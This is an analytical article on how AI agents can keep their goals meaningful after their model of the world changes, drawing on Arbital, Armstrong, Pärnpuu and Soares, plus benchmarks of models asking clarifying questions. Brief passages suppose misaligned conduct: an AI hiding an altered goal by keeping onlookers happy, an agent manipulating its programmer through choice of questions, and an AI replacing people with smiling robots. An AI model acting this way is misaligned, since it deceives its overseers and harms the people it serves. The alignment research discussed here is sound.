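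One reader who commented on Arbital's article went further and called it a dead end to write a model of the world by hand and point to the valuable things in it, even when the valuable thing is diamond. An agent that learned what "diamond" or "programmer" refers to from its perceptions, or from the way people talk, could repeat the process after its model of physics changed, and its idea of the referent would probably adjust by itself. Whether it would adjust as the programmer wanted depends on what the agent had learned the word from. For example, a robot that had heard only "go to the end of the corridor" would still walk past the socket, but it might stop if it had also heard "you need to charge".

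## Changes of ontology that separate the criteria from the motivation

The robot missed its socket because two phrases that described the same place in the old corridor described different places in the new one. Whether a change of ontology causes this kind of problem depends on what it does to the concept in the goal. The concept may carry over unchanged, survive as an approximation, split, or disappear. It may also stay the same while the agent discovers far more things it applies to.

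*Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post on the choice between resembling criteria and motivating goals, says that writers on the subject usually pick examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. The resolution is also fairly obvious in the examples here, provided the agent knows the motive.

| What happens to the old concept | Goal as written | Closest literal match | What the motivation recommends | Do they differ? |
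|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries over whole | A warm house | Fast-moving particles | The same | No |
| Survives as an approximation | Every part of the office at 21 °C | The right energy in every tiny region | The right temperature wherever people can feel it | Only at very small scales |
| One kind becomes several | Diamonds made of carbon | Any nucleus with six protons | Depends on what the diamonds are for | Sometimes |
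| One quantity becomes two | Pleasure over time | A tie between two kinds of time | The time that the person lives through | From one of the two |
| Disappears | Fewer witches | People who look like witches | Less disease | Completely |
| Stays, in a larger world | Economic growth | Growth across the universe | Growth in the society the programmer meant | Yes, here |

### Heat and socks

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines that people value warmth for its own sake, as they value their friends' happiness. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The article argues that the moving particles are the heat, just as a sock is threads woven into a certain shape, so people needn't despair that the universe contains only particles and no heat. It recommends that when one thing turns out to consist of another, people should by default feel about the second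 as they felt about the first. It doesn't claim that consistency requires this, because an agent that stopped caring about warmth altogether would be just as consistent.

Particle motion is the closest match for the old concept because it explains what heat does. Fast particles pass their speed on to slow ones, so heat flows from hot things to cold things, and ice melts when fast particles shake its molecules loose. The motivation leads to the same match, since anyone who wanted a warm house in winter still has one. Although physicists' account of heat changed completely, nobody had to choose between the criteria and the motivation. The conflict over zero-point motion arose only with the later change from classical to quantum physics.

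Temperature does lose something in the translation, because a single particle has energy but no temperature. The concept applies only to large numbers of particles, and even then only approximately. In a gas of $N$ particles, the average energy of motion varies from moment to moment by a fraction of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{3N}}$$

An office of 50 cubic metres contains about $10^{27}$ air molecules, so their average energy varies by roughly one part in 40 trillion. A cube of the same air ten nanometres across contains about 25 molecules, and their average energy varies by about 16%, which corresponds to nearly 50 °C.

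Suppose the programmer had written that every part of the office must be at 21 °C. An agent that modelled single molecules would constantly find tiny regions that deviated from this temperature, and might put great effort into correcting them, though the people in the office would notice no difference. The literal criteria and the motivation still agree for regions large enough for people to feel the deviation, but the motivation gives no reason to correct smaller ones.

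### Which carbon?

In Soares's diamond-making system, the obvious replacement for carbon atoms is nuclei with six protons, but these come in several isotopes, which have different numbers of neutrons. Arbital's discussion of ontology identification asks whether carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, is truly carbon. The second most common isotope is carbon-13, not carbon-14 as that discussion states. CIAAW's *Carbon*, from the international commission on atomic weights, lists carbon-12 as 98.8 to 99.0% of the carbon in ordinary materials and carbon-13 as nearly all the rest. Even in living things, radioactive carbon-14 makes up about one carbon atom in a trillion.

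The written criteria for carbon have several possible matches here. "Six protons" covers every isotope, while "six protons and six neutrons" covers about 99% of what the programmer used to call carbon. If the programmer had told the system to recognise carbon by its atomic weight of 12.01, no atom would match, because 12.01 is the average for a mixture of carbon-12 atoms, which weigh exactly 12 units, and carbon-13 atoms, which weigh about 13.003. "Six protons" is the best of the three because the old model was about chemical bonds, and the number of protons largely determines how an atom bonds. Whether it is good enough depends on why the programmer wanted diamond.

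If the diamonds are for jewellery, both carbon-12 and carbon-13 should count, because nobody looking at a ring can tell them apart. A diamond made entirely of carbon-14 would be a different case, because it would be radioactive and half its atoms would turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. But an agent that makes diamonds from ordinary carbon will never produce one by accident.

If the programmer wanted diamond to carry heat away from electronics, its isotopes matter because they affect how well it conducts heat. Natural diamond has a thermal conductivity of about 2,200 watts per metre per kelvin at room temperature, and according to *Strong Thermal Conductivity Suppression in Isotope Purified Single Crystal Diamond* (2026), removing carbon-13 can raise this above 3,000. Heat travels through diamond as vibrations of the atoms. Physics Today's *Ultrapure silicon brings the heat* (2018)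 explains that these vibrations travel less efficiently when the atoms differ in mass.

It would be natural to conclude that this programmer's "carbon" should mean carbon-12. Measurements on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, suggest otherwise. *Thermal and Thermoelectric Properties of Graphene* (2014) gives these values at room temperature:

| Share of carbon-13 | Conductivity (W/m·K) |
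|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4,419 |
| 1.1% (natural) | 2,792 |
| 50% | 2,197 |
| 99.2% | 2,816 |

Graphene made almost entirely of carbon-13 conducts heat as well as natural graphene, which has about the same proportion of impurity. Mixing isotopes reduces conductivity a lot, while the average mass of the atoms hardly affects it. If diamond behaves the same way, the programmer should want crystals made of a single isotope, and which isotope is not very important.

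Deciding which atoms count as carbon cannot express a preference for crystals that conduct heat well. Equal numbers of carbon-12 and carbon-13 atoms can form either two isotopically pure crystals or two mixed ones of the same size. The pure crystals would conduct heat better, but a utility function that scores each bonded atom by its isotope and adds up the scores will rate the two options equally, whatever the scores are. To serve this programmer, the agent has to change the form of the utility function so that it takes account of an atom's neighbours, and only the programmer's purpose gives it a reason to do so.

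A third programmer might want diamond as a source of radiation. In December 2024, the University of Bristol's *Scientists and engineers produce world's first carbon-14 diamond battery* (2024) announced such a device, built with the UK Atomic Energy Authority. A thin film of carbon-14 diamond gives off electrons, and according to the university, a layer of carbon-12 diamond encloses the film to make it safe. "Six protons" is nearly useless as a criterion for this purpose. An agent that followed it would produce diamond with almost no carbon-14, since 700,000 tonnes of the carbon in living things contain only about a gram of it. This programmer is a little contrived, because someone who had never heard of isotopes would ask for diamond as a radiation source only after coming across a radioactive sample. An agent that knew about the sample would have a good clue to the purpose.

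The concept of pain may split in a similar way. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis, discusses concepts that different physical systems can realise in different ways. For example, two people who touch something hot both feel pain, but their brain activity differs. Suppose a programmer gives an agent the goal of reducing pain, and the agent learns to identify pain with one pattern of brain activity in the patients it has seen. In other people, the closest match to that criterion is the same pattern, but a programmer who wanted to spare people suffering would want the agent to recognise the other patterns too. Pärnpuu suggests that behaviour can give the agent some clues, but warns that it is an unreliable guide to what goes on in a mind.

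### Ten years or six

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, gave an example in 2011 of an agent that believes in Newton's physics and has the goal of maximising pleasure over time. In Newton's physics a single time passes at the same rate for everybody, so the programmer can write

$$U = \int p(t)\,dt$$

where $p(t)$ is how much pleasure a person feels at time $t$. The agent then learns about relativity, in which moving clocks run slow. For a person travelling at speed $v$, a short interval $dt$ on the clocks of people who stay at home corresponds to an interval

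$$d\tau = \sqrt{1 - \frac{v^2}{c^2}}\;dt$$

on the traveller's own clock, where $c$ is the speed of light. Physicists call $\tau$ the traveller's proper time. The $t$ in the utility function could now mean the time on the outside clocks or the proper time.

Suppose one twin flies to a star four light years away and straight back at 80% of the speed of light, while the other stays on Earth. The square root is then 0.6, so the traveller ages six years while the twin on Earth ages ten. If both feel pleasure at a constant intensity of one unit, the twin on Earth scores 10 on either reading. The traveller scores 10 by outside clocks and 6 by proper time.

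Outside time resembles Newton's time because many people share it, and proper time does because it is what a person's watch shows, so resemblance to the old concept does not settle which reading is right. In ordinary life the two are almost the same. Ten years of non-stop flying at the speed of an airliner would separate them by about a tenth of a millisecond, counting only the effect of speed, so nothing in the programmer's experience would have shown which one the formula referred to.

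A programmer who cared about people's experience should choose proper time, because the traveller has had six years' worth of thoughts, meals and good days. The total is ten years by Earth's clocks only because each event on the ship takes longer when measured from Earth, so using that total would give each pleasant moment more weight than it has for the traveller. A programmer who wanted a smiling face on a live broadcast to Earth for the whole ten years would choose Earth's clocks.

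The two readings can lead an agent to act very differently. Suppose a happy person will live another 80 years by their own watch. Under the outside reading, those years count as 133 if the person travels at 80% of the speed of light, and as about 8,000 at 99.995%. An agent with this utility function therefore has a reason to launch happy people into space at nearly the speed of light, although none of them would live a day longer by their own watch. With proper time, the total is 80 at any speed, so the agent has no such reason.

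Armstrong also imagined an agent that reacted in the opposite way and banned happy people from moving. Measuring pleasure in proper time could lead to this if the utility function also had a deadline on outside clocks. If only pleasure in the next ten years of Earth time counts, someone travelling at 80% of the speed of light experiences only six years before the deadline, so the agent would rather keep everyone at home. The traveller still lives the other four years, but after the deadline. The agent has translated duration according to the programmer's purpose but left the deadline with its old meaning, and it needs to ask what the deadline was for too.

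### Caloric, ether and witches

When a concept turns out to refer to nothing, replacing it with the nearest match can be a serious mistake. Before physicists understood heat as motion, many believed in caloric, a fluid that flowed from hot things into cold ones. Arbital considers someone who adopted this theory and decided that caloric was what made warmth valuable. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, this person could look for the most similar thing in the universe, which might be electricity, or could give up on warmth. Arbital prefers to go back to the liking for warmth that came before the theory and connect it to the motion of particles. A house full of electric charge can be freezing, so the closest match to caloric need not provide the warmth that the person originally liked.

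When physicists abandon a concept, one goal that refers to it can still make sense while another becomes pointless. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light was a wave in an invisible medium called the ether, an idea their successors dropped. Suppose an engineer of the period gave a machine the goal of sending strong waves through the ether to ships. The obvious replacement for the ether is the electromagnetic field, which carries the waves, and the ships still get their messages. Suppose another engineer, worried that motion through the ether would spoil delicate measurements, told a machine to hold an instrument at rest in it. The machine could replace the ether with something such as the average motion of distant galaxies, and burn a lot of fuel keeping the instrument still relative to that. But the engineer wanted good measurements, and the machine can switch off its engines without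 spoiling them.

In the most extreme example, from Pärnpuu, somebody in the Middle Ages builds a machine to eradicate disease. The builder believes that witches cause disease, so the machine's model includes this belief, and its goal is to eliminate as many witches as possible. It measures its success by the level of disease and eventually finds that killing witches makes no difference. The closest thing to a witch in its new ontology is presumably someone whose neighbours accuse them of witchcraft. An agent that kept its literal criteria would therefore go on killing people, while one that worked from the motivation would turn to bacteria and viruses.

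Pärnpuu finds it hard to imagine how anyone could justify the move from "witches cause diseases" to "bacteria and viruses cause diseases", because the usual links between an old category and a new one are missing. This is a serious difficulty for a method that matches concepts by resemblance, since bacteria don't resemble witches. An agent that knows the aim was to reduce disease hardly faces this difficulty, because it can drop the old category and study what makes people ill. Pärnpuu's machine already measures its success by the level of disease, so its specification contains the purpose as well as the mistaken means. If the builder had written only "eliminate witches", the machine would have had to find out about disease some other way.

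### A larger world

A concept can also cause problems without changing. Pärnpuu describes an agent that does everyday jobs, such as building houses and driving people to work, and chooses among them by their effect on things like economic growth in its environment. Then it learns astrophysics. Compared with the whole universe, the effect of driving one person to work is practically zero, so the agent may lose interest in that job or do something undesirable. Taken literally, its environment now includes other galaxies, but the programmer was thinking of a town or a planet.

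An agent should sometimes take into account a part of the world that its programmer left out. Pärnpuu gives the example of a language system that has processed only letters and then learns about punctuation. "You know what this is" can be a statement or a question, depending on the mark at the end, and a comma after "what" changes the meaning again. The programmer wanted the system to understand language, so it should use the new marks.

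To tell the two situations apart, Pärnpuu suggests that the agent simulate its work with both the old model and the enlarged one, and keep whichever gives the higher success rate. This test works for the language system if it measures success by how closely its own texts resemble human ones. Learning punctuation improves the resemblance, and the measure means the same thing before and after. The test would not help the driver, whose measure of success has itself become ambiguous. Pärnpuu acknowledges part of this problem, noting that a damaged evaluation might go on producing results without any sign of error.

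### One problem or several?

Earlier writers had mostly treated the translation of goals between ontologies as a single problem, but Pärnpuu argues that it is several problems, which differ in difficulty and in how they can be solved. Translation is easy for concepts such as heat, where a "bridge law" connects a term in the old theory to one in the new. It is harder for concepts with many physical realisations, such as pain. The hardest cases are those where the old and new theories share evidence but have no logical connection between their concepts. Following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, Pärnpuu puts the change from Newton to Einstein in this group, and says that the agent would need some understanding of the theories to handle it. Other problems come from a change of context, as with the driver, or with a hand gesture that is friendly in one country and rude in another.

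In the thesis, Pärnpuu leaves open whether one solution might eventually cover all the problems, but leans towards thinking that it might. Pärnpuu adds that most real cases involve several of them at once.

Pärnpuu's thesis advises starting with the easier problems, which seems sound for building a translation map. However, the difficulty of translating a concept is a poor guide to whether the literal criteria will serve the programmer's purpose. Carbon has an excellent bridge law, "six protons", but that criterion still fails the programmer who wanted to conduct heat. Witches have no bridge law, yet the programmer's motivation gives a clear answer. The thesis expects the worst trouble between Newton and Einstein, but even there a person who cares about experience can choose between the two kinds of time fairly easily. An agent that asks for the purpose will therefore find some of the thesis's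 hard cases easy, though it will also have to think about some that the thesis considers easy.

### How dangerous is a scrambled goal?

Pärnpuu also reproduces a ranking that Armstrong published in 2011 of what could happen to an agent's utility function if the translation fails:

| Result of the change | Danger | Armstrong's comment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't make sense of the world | None | Very unlikely |
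| The goal is completely scrambled, and the agent can't affect how well it does | Low | Likelihood uncertain |
| The goal is completely scrambled, but the agent can affect how well it does | Very high | People may be able to detect the change |
| The old goal survives with a lot of noise | Maximal | Hard to detect |
| The old goal survives with some noise | High | Some precautions may still work |

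Armstrong considers a noisy version of the old goal more dangerous than a completely alien one, because people would have more trouble noticing that anything had changed. This is an informal judgement, without a model or an experiment behind it, and readers disputed parts of it when it appeared. One objected that an alien goal might be equally hard to detect, since an AI about as clever as people would see the advantage of keeping its onlookers happy. The same reader doubted that an agent with almost no influence over its utility would become "catatonic", as Armstrong expected. It might instead gather resources to look for some influence, or behave destructively for a tiny advantage. The diamond-maker that chases a tiny probability of fundamental carbon would behave this way.

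The mistakes that come from literal matching are also harder to detect than the word "noise" suggests. Noise would cause small errors everywhere, so people could hope to catch it by testing. An agent that counts pleasure by outside clocks makes no detectable error about anybody on Earth, but is wrong by a factor of 100 about people on a fast enough ship. If the danger depends on how hard a fault is to detect, as Armstrong supposes, goals like this belong near the top of the ranking.

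The same critic also denied that the kind of agent Armstrong had in mind would face a crisis. If its designers specify both its utility function and its prior (the probabilities it starts with) in terms of one ontology, it can never abandon that ontology. It will either become more and more confused or behave like AIXI-atomic. In both cases its utility function still applies, though perhaps no longer to the things its designers meant.

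This is correct about agents built that way, which never need to translate a concept. The critic doubted that anyone would build such an agent, and expected it to matter more how well an AI extends its values to new situations of any kind. The critic also thought that an AI that did this well before a change of ontology would almost certainly keep doing it well afterwards, but that depends on why it had done well. Three agents could make diamonds for the jeweller, the electronics firm and the battery maker, and satisfy all of them for years, as long as every order came with a sample to copy. If an order came without a sample, only an agent that had learned what its customer used the diamonds for would know what to make.

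## Noticing that a specification no longer settles the case

An agent that receives an order for diamonds without a sample can ask the customer what the diamonds are for, but it first has to notice that it doesn't know. Its written criteria may not help it notice, because applying them can still produce definite answers after those answers have stopped making sense.

Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, imagine an AI police officer that defines death as the heart stopping, as people did before the twentieth century. It would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. The old definition worked because a stopped heart always came with other features, such as permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain, and was easier to check. Transplant surgery then made it possible for a patient's heart to stop without the other features following. According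 to Franklin and colleagues, nearly every concept outside mathematics is a similar bundle of correlated features, which can stop occurring together when circumstances change.

Armstrong, who worked on that paper, calls this "model splintering". A goal splinters when it has several reasonable extensions to the new circumstances, or none. Finding a good extension is "concept extrapolation". Every surgeon is a clear case under the police officer's definition, so the officer will notice a problem only if it looks for other definitions that fitted the old cases equally well.

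### Models, refinements and refactorings

Armstrong has set out a formal version of this search. A model consists of three things:

$$M = \{F, E, Q\}$$

$F$ is a set of features, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas. $E$ is the set of environments that the model covers, each described by the values of its features. $Q$ is a probability distribution that the agent uses to predict some features from others. In the ideal gas model, for example, $Q$ gives the pressure from the volume, temperature and amount of gas, and $E$ contains only environments with ordinary temperatures and pressures.

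A new model $M^* = \{F^*, E^*, Q^*\}$ is a refinement of the old one if it covers everything the old one did and is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. To compare them, the agent needs a map $q$ that takes new environments to old ones. The van der Waals model of gases adds a feature that the ideal gas model lacks, the volume that the molecules themselves take up, and here $q$ simply forgets that feature. The agent can then check the new model's predictions in the old model's terms:

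$$Q^*_0(E_1 \mid E_2) = Q^*\big(q^{-1}(E_1) \mid q^{-1}(E_2)\big)$$

where $q^{-1}(E_1)$ is the set of new environments that correspond to $E_1$.

De Blanc's translation map assigns every new state to old ones. Armstrong's $q$ is defined only on a part of the new environments, $E^*_0$, which contains the counterparts of the old ones. If $R$ is the old reward function, a refactoring of $R$ is any reward function $R^*$ in the new model that agrees with it there:

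$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*)) \quad \text{for every } e^* \text{ in } E^*_0$$

Outside $E^*_0$, a refactoring can take any value. De Blanc's method fills in those values by matching predictions. Armstrong's method leaves them open, so the agent can see whether there is a choice to make.

### A red cube with fur

Armstrong borrows Yudkowsky's example of a factory that handles two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and stay dark at night, and bleggs are furred blue eggs that contain vanadium and glow. A programmer rewards an agent for the number of rubes and, in the specification, identifies them by their red colour.

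The agent could also count smooth objects, cubes or objects that don't glow, and get the same total. In fact, every weighted sum

$$R^* = \alpha R_{\text{red}} + \beta R_{\text{smooth}} + \gamma R_{\text{cube}} + \delta R_{\text{dark}}$$

is a refactoring as long as the four weights add up to 1. While the factory contains only ordinary rubes and bleggs, all these functions agree, so the agent can learn new features without its goal splintering. It could even learn to distinguish reddish purple from red, provided the reddish-purple objects were rubes in every other way.

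Then a red, furred cube that doesn't glow comes down the line.

| Object | Counting by colour | Counting by texture | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred cube | 1 | 0 | $1 - \beta$ |

The new object counts fully by colour and not at all by texture, so its weighted sum is $1-\beta$. This can be any number, since the old cases don't limit $\beta$. Under Armstrong's first definition, a refinement splinters a reward if two refactorings disagree on any environment with a probability above zero, so this refinement clearly splinters the reward.

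That definition is too easily satisfied. Suppose the new object is an ordinary rube. "Count the red objects, except this one" agrees with the old reward in every old environment and disagrees about the new rube, so by this definition a normal delivery would splinter the goal. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" refactorings, which approximately match the old reward on $E^*_0$, are simple to define from the new features and the old reward, and use features that are themselves simple. Without the last condition, someone could hide the exception inside a feature such as "red and not that one".

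Under the full definition, a refinement splinters $R$ if $R$ has no natural refactoring, or if it has at least two that differ substantially. Pleasure over time splinters when physics comes to include two kinds of time, because it then has at least two such refactorings. The goal of eliminating witches may have no natural refactoring at all.

Whether a difference is substantial depends on the task. In a factory that holds a billion rubes, a manager checking the stock can ignore the furred cube, because it changes the total by one part in a billion, but a robot that has to put the cube in one bin or the other can't.

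A preference for simple rules can also exclude the right answer. One reader of Armstrong's proposal imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave them there, but the naturalness conditions exclude rules like "sort everything except these two", which seems unnatural only to someone who doesn't know what the display case is for.

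Daniel Filan raised a related objection in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, grows longer almost every day. Past evidence doesn't rule out that someone who wants a high bank balance will want a low one once the chain reaches a certain length. Armstrong agreed that this kind of splintering happens constantly, but said that few of the possible extensions are useful, and that an agent should ignore a sudden reversal unless something in the person's behaviour hints at it. Filan pointed out that a longer blockchain and a world in which everyone has lost consciousness are both new, and that people know which of the two matters from their own values rather than from the formal definition.

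In the interview, Armstrong was not sure the formalism would be useful except as a tool for thinking. In slides on the website of the Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute, he lists the difficulty of understanding transitions between models as one of the formalism's shortcomings.

### Going back to the first examples

An agent that checks for splintering one step at a time can miss it. Suppose every red object in the training environment is a cube, every blue one is an egg, and the agent can see only colour. The agent then moves to the wider world, where colour and shape vary independently. Since it still sees only colour, its reward has one natural extension, "count the red objects". When it later learns to recognise shapes, "count the red objects" still has a clear meaning, so it again finds no ambiguity.

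If the agent had compared its final model directly with the training environment, it would have found two natural refactorings, counting red objects and counting cubes, which the programmer's examples never distinguished. Instead, it chose between them by accident, because it visited the wider world before it could see shapes. A robot trained in de Blanc's four-place corridor could make the same mistake. If it visited longer corridors while it could recognise only end walls, it would settle on "stand at the right end". When it later learned to count its steps, it would have no reason to consider whether the goal involved a socket.

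Armstrong therefore wants the agent to check for splintering against its model of the training environment every time, not against its latest version of the reward. This requires it to keep the original examples, or a good enough model of them, and re-examine them whenever it learns to detect a new feature. This can reveal features that nobody noticed during training. For example, an agent that learns to detect metals can establish that all the rubes in its training set contained palladium. If it then finds that many rubes elsewhere contain vanadium, it knows its examples don't cover them.

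### Features that never varied

A training set gives no information about a feature that is the same in every example. Armstrong imagines an AI that learns to distinguish happy humans from sad ones and ends up replacing humans with humanoid robots. Everyone in its examples was human, so being human made no difference to the reward.

Armstrong's remedy is to give the agent a second score for keeping the world similar to the training environment:

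$$R_M(e) = \log Q(e)$$

This is close to zero for a world that is likely under the training model, and very negative for one that is almost impossible under it. The simplest way to use it is to add it to the original reward with some weight. Suppose the agent has two options. It can make real people fairly happy, for a reward of 8, in a world with a probability of 1 in 100 under the training model, or it can fill the world with smiling robots, for the maximum reward of 10, in a world with a probability of 1 in a trillion. With a weight of one half, the first option scores $8 - 2.3 = 5.7$ and the second scores $10 - 13.8 = -3.8$.

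The outcome depends heavily on how we combine the scores. Armstrong suggests multiplying the second score by how far the reward falls short of its maximum. In this example, the people then get $2 \times (-4.6) = -9.2$, while the robots get zero because their reward is at its maximum. The robots score higher because the penalty for strangeness disappears in exactly the worlds where the agent has maximised the flawed reward.

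Even a well-designed penalty would probably be too strict. It would apply to every moment after training, because time is a feature too and those moments lie outside the training set. It would also count it against a world if people there lacked some trait that everyone in the examples happened to share. Armstrong suggests two corrections. The programmer can add negative examples, such as robots, so that the original reward covers the difference. The programmer can also list features that may vary freely, such as the date, or features that no longer need to go together. For example, a medical AI that learned from healthy people could be told to protect brain activity even where digestion fails. But each exemption gives the agent another way to go wrong, and the programmer has to think of the features in advance to choose the exemptions well.

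### Wind before brains

Soares described the same gap as an open problem in 2015. The problem is how a system given a set of labelled outcomes can identify the dimensions about which the labels provide little information, and ask its operators about them. A training set of happy and suffering people doesn't show whether brains matter, since everyone in it has one. It may not show whether the wind or the altitude matters either. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and elevation in its second, and doesn't ask whether brains are necessary until long after the programmers have lost interest.

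Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the problem "inductive ambiguity identification" and review techniques that might solve it. In the version of the tank parable they use, the photographs show all the Soviet tanks in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. A classifier that tracks its uncertainty about whether brightness matters would be unsure how to label an American tank in sunshine, but only if it already has a variable for brightness. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one, for example, about 95% of the time, and it would often give such a picture both labels. But a 5% error rate is far too high for a system that could cause a disaster with a single mistake.

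The technique with the strongest guarantee is KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples. When a new case arrives, it outputs an answer only if all the remaining hypotheses give the same one. Otherwise it outputs the symbol $\bot$, and a person supplies the label. If one of the hypotheses is right and the person never makes a mistake, every answer the learner gives is correct. In the simplest version, each label the person supplies eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with $N$ hypotheses requests at most $N - 1$ labels.

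With two hypotheses, tank type and brightness, the learner needs only one question. But suppose 20 background features never varied in training, and each may or may not be necessary for an outcome to count as good. That makes $2^{20}$ hypotheses, and the guarantee allows more than a million questions. Taylor and colleagues report that efficient algorithms exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and that the guarantee fails if the set doesn't contain the truth. It is hard to be sure the set does when the programmer's concept may depend on something nobody has thought of.

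Nothing in KWIK learning makes a system ask about brains first, either. The system asks about whatever comes up, so in a windy place it would start with the wind. Soares suggests that a system with a good enough model of people may already have the information it needs to infer that they care more about brains than about wind. Studying how people learn concepts from a few examples might also help.

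An agent that looks only for resemblance between old and new cases can list their differences, but it needs at least a rough idea of the programmer's underlying motivation to tell which differences are worth asking about. Asking therefore doesn't fully avoid guessing the motivation, although a rough idea is much easier to get than an exact one.

### Finding the coin

Experiments on concept extrapolation have used much simpler goals. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes a task built from handwritten digits. The label is "zero" for a zero above another zero, and "one" for a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could use any of hundreds of curves and strokes. Given many unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can vary independently, while the strokes within a digit occur together.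 An agent therefore needs some experience of the new environment before it can tell which alternatives are worth considering.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the video game used in the well-known experiment with the misplaced coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

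Their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), started with the same training. The agent then explored 50 of the new levels for 50 steps each, without receiving any reward. ACE compared what the agent saw in those levels with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, which turned out to correspond to the coin and the right-hand end. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For the other version, a person looked at two pictures, one typical of each candidate, and chose the correct one. This version then practised for 100,000 steps with the chosen candidate as its reward.

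| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over moving right at random |
|---|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% | – |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The value in the first row is high because the coin often lies on the way. The standard agent did hardly better, and sometimes jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin visible behind the agent. In the same situation, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

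This is good evidence that an agent can find the relevant ambiguity in its goal and that a person can then resolve it with a single choice. That choice added about six percentage points compared with averaging. But the evidence comes from one game, and ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't examine how it produced the candidates. The standard agent also didn't get the extra practice on the new levels, which may account for some of the difference. The method produced only two candidates, and an agent with a million couldn't show someone a picture of each. A coin and a wall are also easy to tell apart, and Armstrong said of an earlier image task that the choice of two reflected a human judgement about which features are important.

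### When a question is worth its cost

Even a relevant ambiguity may not justify a question. Armstrong proposes a way to measure how much it matters. Each candidate reward function $r$ gets a weight $f(r)$, which is larger if $r$ is simple and fits the labelled examples well. Let $m(r)$ be the highest expected reward the agent could get if it pursued $r$ alone. The measure is

$$\sum_r f(r)\,m(r) \;-\; m\Big(\sum_r f(r)\,r\Big)$$

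The first term is what the agent could achieve if it knew which candidate was right, and the second is what it can achieve by pursuing a weighted mixture. When the weights are probabilities that add up to 1, decision theorists call the difference the value of perfect information.

Suppose the door and the socket are equally likely to be the purpose. In the old corridor both are at place four, so the robot gets a reward of 1 whichever is right, and the measure is $1 - 1 = 0$. In the new corridor they are in different places. A robot that knew the purpose would still get 1, but one that has to guess gets 0.5 on average, so the measure is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If asking a question would reduce the robot's reward by less than 0.5, it should ask.

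When mistakes are costly, the case for asking is stronger. Suppose an agent has two possible extensions of its goal, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Acting on the right one is worth 10 and acting on the wrong one is worth $-50$. A question costs 2 and always gets a correct answer. The agent has three options:

- Acting on the likelier extension is worth $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-50) = -8$.
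- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Asking and then acting is worth $10 - 2 = 8$.

Although the agent is probably right, acting at once is the worst option. If $p$ is the probability of the likelier extension, acting is worth $60p - 50$. This is better than doing nothing when $p$ is above about 0.833, and better than asking only when $p$ is above about 0.967. In general, for a gain $G$, a loss $L$ and a question that costs $c$, acting beats asking when

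$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{G + L}$$

If the loss from the wrong choice were 1 instead of 50, the threshold would fall to about 0.82. An agent that used the same confidence threshold for every decision would therefore ask too often about small matters or too rarely about serious ones.

The calculation assumes that the programmer's answer is correct. If the programmer is right with probability $a$, an agent that does as it is told has an expected value of $60a - 52$, which is only 2 at $a = 0.9$ and negative when $a$ is below about 0.87. Programmers are most likely to give wrong answers about cases they have never imagined, and an agent that has revised its model of physics will face many such cases.

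An agent can also influence the answer. Someone who hasn't thought about longer corridors might say yes to "Should I stand at the end?" and also to "Should I stand three steps from the wall?" If the agent can predict both answers, it can choose its own goal by choosing the question. Armstrong suggests giving the agent examples of questions people have labelled as manipulative or honest, so it can prefer the honest ones. But a sufficiently capable agent might also be able to predict and steer the labels. People would then have nothing more to teach it, and it would have to extrapolate on its own.

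If nobody can answer, the agent can fall back on cautious plans that do reasonably well under every candidate reward. It may also struggle to tell who counts as the programmer if its new ontology has changed that concept too.

### Do language models ask?

Researchers can test whether language models notice gaps in their instructions by deleting parts of them. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this to tasks from three existing benchmarks, producing 285 underspecified versions. The researchers checked the effect of each deletion by having agents attempt the task several times. Some deletions made every attempt fail, some gave mixed results, and some were harmless because the agents reliably guessed what was missing.

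The researchers then gave the agents a tool for asking questions. A second language model, which had the missing details, played the user and answered only questions about them. On one of the three benchmarks, asking recovered much, but not all, of the performance lost when details were missing. Five models had solved 87–100% of the original tasks in at least one of three attempts. With one detail missing, they solved 45–61%, and the question tool raised this to 63–76%. With two details missing, the tool raised the range from 35–44% to 66–81%.

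Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and Google's Gemini models asked too few. They endorse asking when the information is worth more than the interruption, the delay and the loss of the user's trust, but they measured benefits and costs separately and did not calculate the point at which asking becomes worthwhile. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that in 100 sessions per model, on a subset of the same kind of task, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2 had on average already taken 43% of its actions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had taken 50%. By then, an agent may already have acted on a wrong guess.

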